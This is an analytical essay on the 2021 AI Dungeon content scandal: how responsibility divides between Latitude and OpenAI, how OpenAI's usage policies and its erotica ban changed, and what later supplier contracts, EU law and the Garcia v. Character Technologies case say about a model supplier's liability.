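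Latitude and OpenAI had each chosen some of the model's training data. Latitude picked the texts for fine-tuning and admits that it should have screened them better. It removed the unsafe text that players had found and trained a new model. The new model still produced prohibited content, and Latitude concluded that OpenAI's base model "also contained unsafe data".

Latitude does not explain how it knew. OpenAI ran the base model on its own servers, so Latitude probably judged by the model's output. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model can combine subjects it learned from separate texts. A player's earlier lines could also have steered the new model much as they had steered the old one.

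OpenAI has admitted the general point, though. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it explained that it had filtered toxic text from GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have because it at first viewed the model as "an internal research artifact rather than a production system". It did not mention AI Dungeon or describe the toxic text. Still, only OpenAI could have cleaned the base model, and it had already put that model on sale.

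### Who knew of the risk

Latitude had the earliest clear warning, from its own players in December 2019, sixteen months before the April filter.

OpenAI may not have known about these particular stories until 2021, but it had already described open-ended text generators as especially prone to misuse. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had also found, in a study cited by WIRED, that all five language models they tested, including OpenAI's, could produce toxic text when prompted with text from the web. OpenAI nevertheless exempted Latitude from its filters.

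One reason may be that OpenAI was preparing for other kinds of misuse. In March 2022 it wrote that it had first designed its rules and misuse detection around the dangers it expected, such as misleading political content and malware. By then it had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, often for purposes it had not expected or had not thought would be so common. Its examples included spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. The role-playing, like the misuse of AI Dungeon, was a misuse of interactive fiction.

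### Who had agreed to deal with it

Neither OpenAI nor Latitude appears to have published their 2021 contract. Under OpenAI's general rules from the GPT-3 period, any app that served more than five people counted as live, according to Packt's *Going live*, a chapter of a book for developers. If a developer went live without approval, OpenAI could revoke its access immediately and without warning.

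Later contracts state the division of duties more fully. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) make the usage policy part of the agreement. OpenAI's services agreement, in the version available in June 2025, holds the customer "responsible for all activities that occur under its Account", including those of people who use the customer's app. If the 2021 contract was similar, Latitude was responsible to OpenAI for what its players did, and the players were responsible to Latitude under the game's terms of service. None of these terms made OpenAI responsible to the players.

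However, what each company knew is a better guide to blame than the contract, because a contract can make a customer responsible for faults in a model that the customer cannot inspect. By that test, Latitude bears the larger share of the blame for the state of the game before April 2021. OpenAI also bears a substantial share, because it waived its own filters for the type of app it considered riskiest.

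### One supplier and a short deadline

Blame for the rushed filter is harder to divide. OpenAI was Latitude's only supplier of language models, and Latitude feared being cut off unless it adopted OpenAI's filters or quickly built its own. Without GPT-3, it would have had to offer its paying subscribers a weaker model.

The deadline excuses Latitude less than the company suggests. Latitude could have used the previous sixteen months to build a filter, test it on innocent stories and give players a way to report mistakes. The deadline also doesn't explain why Latitude began the test without telling its players. OpenAI might share the blame for that, since by late May Latitude needed OpenAI's approval for its communications, but Latitude does not say whether it already needed that approval in April.

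The content gave OpenAI good reason to hurry. Its exemption also meant that the game had no filter the two companies had already tested and adjusted together. They could have done that work at any time in the previous ten months.

Latitude now writes that "we are accountable for choosing our tech partners". It changed its main supplier and redesigned the game so that it no longer depends on any single supplier. It also parted with employees and consultants whose advice it had come to regret.

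A developer that uses several model suppliers is less vulnerable to losing one, but it has to follow several sets of rules. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 companies and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, OpenAI's had 46, and a smaller company, Writer, had 14. Only 21 of the 30 policies explicitly mentioned harm to children or child sexual abuse material. The other nine companies may still have prohibited it, because Klyman counted a restriction only where a policy used nearly the same words, and a general ban on illegal content would cover much of the same material. Since a scene that one supplier permits may break another's rules, the developer has to decide which text each model may receive.

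### The ban on erotica

Adler links one change in OpenAI's rules directly to AI Dungeon. He writes that OpenAI prohibited erotic uses of its models after the discovery in spring 2021 and "months of debate over user freedom", but he gives no exact date. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has one entry that fits, the addition of content guidelines on 15 November 2021. By March 2022 OpenAI was listing erotic content as a violation of its content policy, so the ban probably came with those guidelines.

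The reason for the ban is less clear. Adler writes that OpenAI was worried about users' intense emotional attachments to chatbots, especially among people with mental health problems, and not about erotica itself. He says the company also lacked the tools to manage erotic uses safely. But in a March 2022 article that Adler co-wrote, OpenAI said it had found erotic content to be correlated with misuse, and did not mention attachment. Adler's essay dates from autumn 2025, when people were arguing about emotional dependence on ChatGPT, which may have influenced his memory. OpenAI may also have had both reasons and published only one.

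### Changes with no proven link

OpenAI made its other changes after the episode, but does not attribute them to it in any of its documents. The changelog does not show the new prohibition that Latitude remembers from early 2021. It has no entries between 12 March and 4 August that year, and the August entry concerns code generation. Latitude may still be right, because OpenAI had separate policies for use cases and for content until February 2023, and the changelog may not include every change to the content policy.

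OpenAI's largest change was to monitor apps after launch instead of approving them beforehand. In October 2022 it let developers launch as soon as they had submitted an app for review, provided they followed its policies. On 9 November it stopped requiring registration and said it would look for violations using "automated and manual methods".

AI Dungeon would have been a good argument for this change. OpenAI said in March 2021 that it reviewed every app, yet by its own account it learned of the problem a month later from a monitoring system. That system already existed, so the scandal cannot have been the reason for building it. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since reviewing every app by hand becomes expensive as customers multiply.

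The timing of the November 2021 guidelines supports this second explanation. Three days after adding them, OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list for its API and credited "progress with safeguards". It later said it had done so because it was increasingly confident in its ability to detect misuse. OpenAI may have written down its content rules partly because it was about to admit thousands of developers it had not individually vetted.

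OpenAI merged its use-case and content policies in February 2023 and added more detail on industries it considered high-risk. In October 2025 it adopted one policy for all its products, so the same rules now cover ChatGPT users and companies that use its models through the API. Both changes appear to be routine reorganization, and nothing connects them with Latitude.

In March 2022, OpenAI admitted that it had "taken longer to address some instances of misuse" where it lacked clear policies on the subject. This matches Latitude's complaint that the prohibition came late and suddenly, and Adler's part in the article makes a connection to Latitude plausible. But OpenAI named no customer, and it had plenty of other cases to learn from.

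### The 2022 joint recommendation

In June 2022 OpenAI published *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) with Cohere and AI21 Labs, which also sell access to language models. It recommends that providers publish rules against harmful uses and build systems to enforce them. It suggests limits on how much a customer can use the model, content filters, approval before launch and monitoring for unusual activity. It also recommends that providers document their models' weaknesses and share what they learn about misuse.

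Under one clause, providers should have high standards for the working conditions of their own reviewers of model output and set clear standards for outside vendors, such as letting data labelers opt out of a task.

The documents suggest that the clause on protecting workers from disturbing text had a broader origin than AI Dungeon and the Taskup leak. Three months before the clause appeared, OpenAI had called the mental health of people who label toxic text "an industry-wide challenge". It also hired workers in Kenya to help build a content filter for its GPT models, as a reporter who met them recounts in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. The clause would not have stopped a worker from leaking AI Dungeon players' text, because the three companies did not mention keeping users' text confidential.

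### The plan to bring erotica back

On 14 October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI had "mitigated" the mental health problems linked to ChatGPT and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Adler objected that Altman had offered little evidence that the problems had eased. He asked OpenAI to publish regular figures, perhaps quarterly, on mental health risks among its users. The company had just released statistics on suicidal thoughts and psychosis, but no earlier figures to show whether anything had improved.

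OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). One obstacle was that ChatGPT's predictions of users' ages were wrong more than 10% of the time, which could have let minors in, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). Investors had also become alarmed after Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, generated child sexual abuse material. In an explanation close to Adler's for the original ban, OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

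The shelved plan concerned ChatGPT, but the written rules for developers had meanwhile loosened. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from 29 October, prohibit sexual violence, intimate content without consent and anything that sexualises minors, but contain no general ban on sexual content between adults. The November 2026 version does not contain one either. The changelog does not record when the old ban ended.

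Even when the usage policy permits a scene and the developer complies with the contract, the model may refuse to write it. Klyman distinguishes policies that bind users from policies that govern the model's own behaviour. A provider can enforce the second kind by training the model to refuse or by filtering its replies.

### Contracts and European law today

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates to 12 November 2026, is stricter than OpenAI's on sexual content. It prohibits depicting sex acts and holding erotic chats. It also bans sexualising minors "including in fictional settings", a point that AI Dungeon's players disputed. The policy binds both developers and their apps' users. Developers of public chatbots must tell users that they are talking to an AI, and those whose products serve minors have further duties. Anthropic can warn a customer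 that it suspects of a violation, or slow or cut off the customer's access. A developer whose adult stories comply with OpenAI's policy could lose access to Anthropic's models over the same stories.

OpenAI has also brought back a limited form of prior approval. Since 20 November 2026, companies have needed OpenAI's permission to give others direct access to its models (OpenAI, *November 2026 Usage Policies update*, 2026). Apps that only use a model to power their features do not need permission. AI Dungeon would probably count as such an app, although WIRED described the 2021 game as offering "relatively unconstrained access" to OpenAI's technology, which is close to direct access.

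The European Union's AI Act deals with this relationship mainly through disclosure. Providers of general-purpose models must give their acceptable use policies to the EU's AI Office and to the companies that build on the models, as Klyman explains. The Act does not require providers to enforce those policies or to prohibit any particular use. Companies that build on a model have their own duties, such as the Article 50 requirement to design systems that deal directly with people so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. AI Dungeon's players already knew this, so a written policy would have helped Latitude more in 2021. Having one from the start might have settled whether the prohibition was new.

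### Can a supplier be liable for another company's chatbot?

An American court came close to answering this in a case about Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user, died by suicide. She also sued Google, where the company's founders had worked on language models. Google replied that it had not made or distributed the app.

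In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed two claims against Google to proceed. At that stage the court had to treat Garcia's allegations as true, so it decided only that they could support a case.

The first claim treated Google as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, such a company can be liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially helped build the component into a product and this work made the product defective and caused the harm. The court held that using technology similar to what Google had made public would not be enough. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and had supplied computing services that the app could not have existed without.

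The second claim, that Google had aided and abetted the wrongdoing, required actual knowledge and substantial assistance. Garcia pointed to internal Google research on the dangers of its model LaMDA, on which she said the app was built. The court also distinguished Google's services, which it understood to be tailored to Character Technologies, from a social network open to everyone. It declined at that point to decide that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment.

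JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle the claims before a verdict, and that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. The companies also agreed to settle similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court documents did not disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026).

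OpenAI's position in 2021 was in some ways more exposed to the component claim than Google's. Nobody disputed that AI Dungeon used OpenAI's model, and OpenAI had spent weeks testing and fine-tuning that model with Latitude. The filter exemption also makes OpenAI's service look less like a standard service offered to everybody. Aiding and abetting would be harder to show, because OpenAI demanded action once its monitoring found the stories. The players' main complaints, about wrongful bans and strangers reading their stories, are also very different from a claim that a defective product caused a death.
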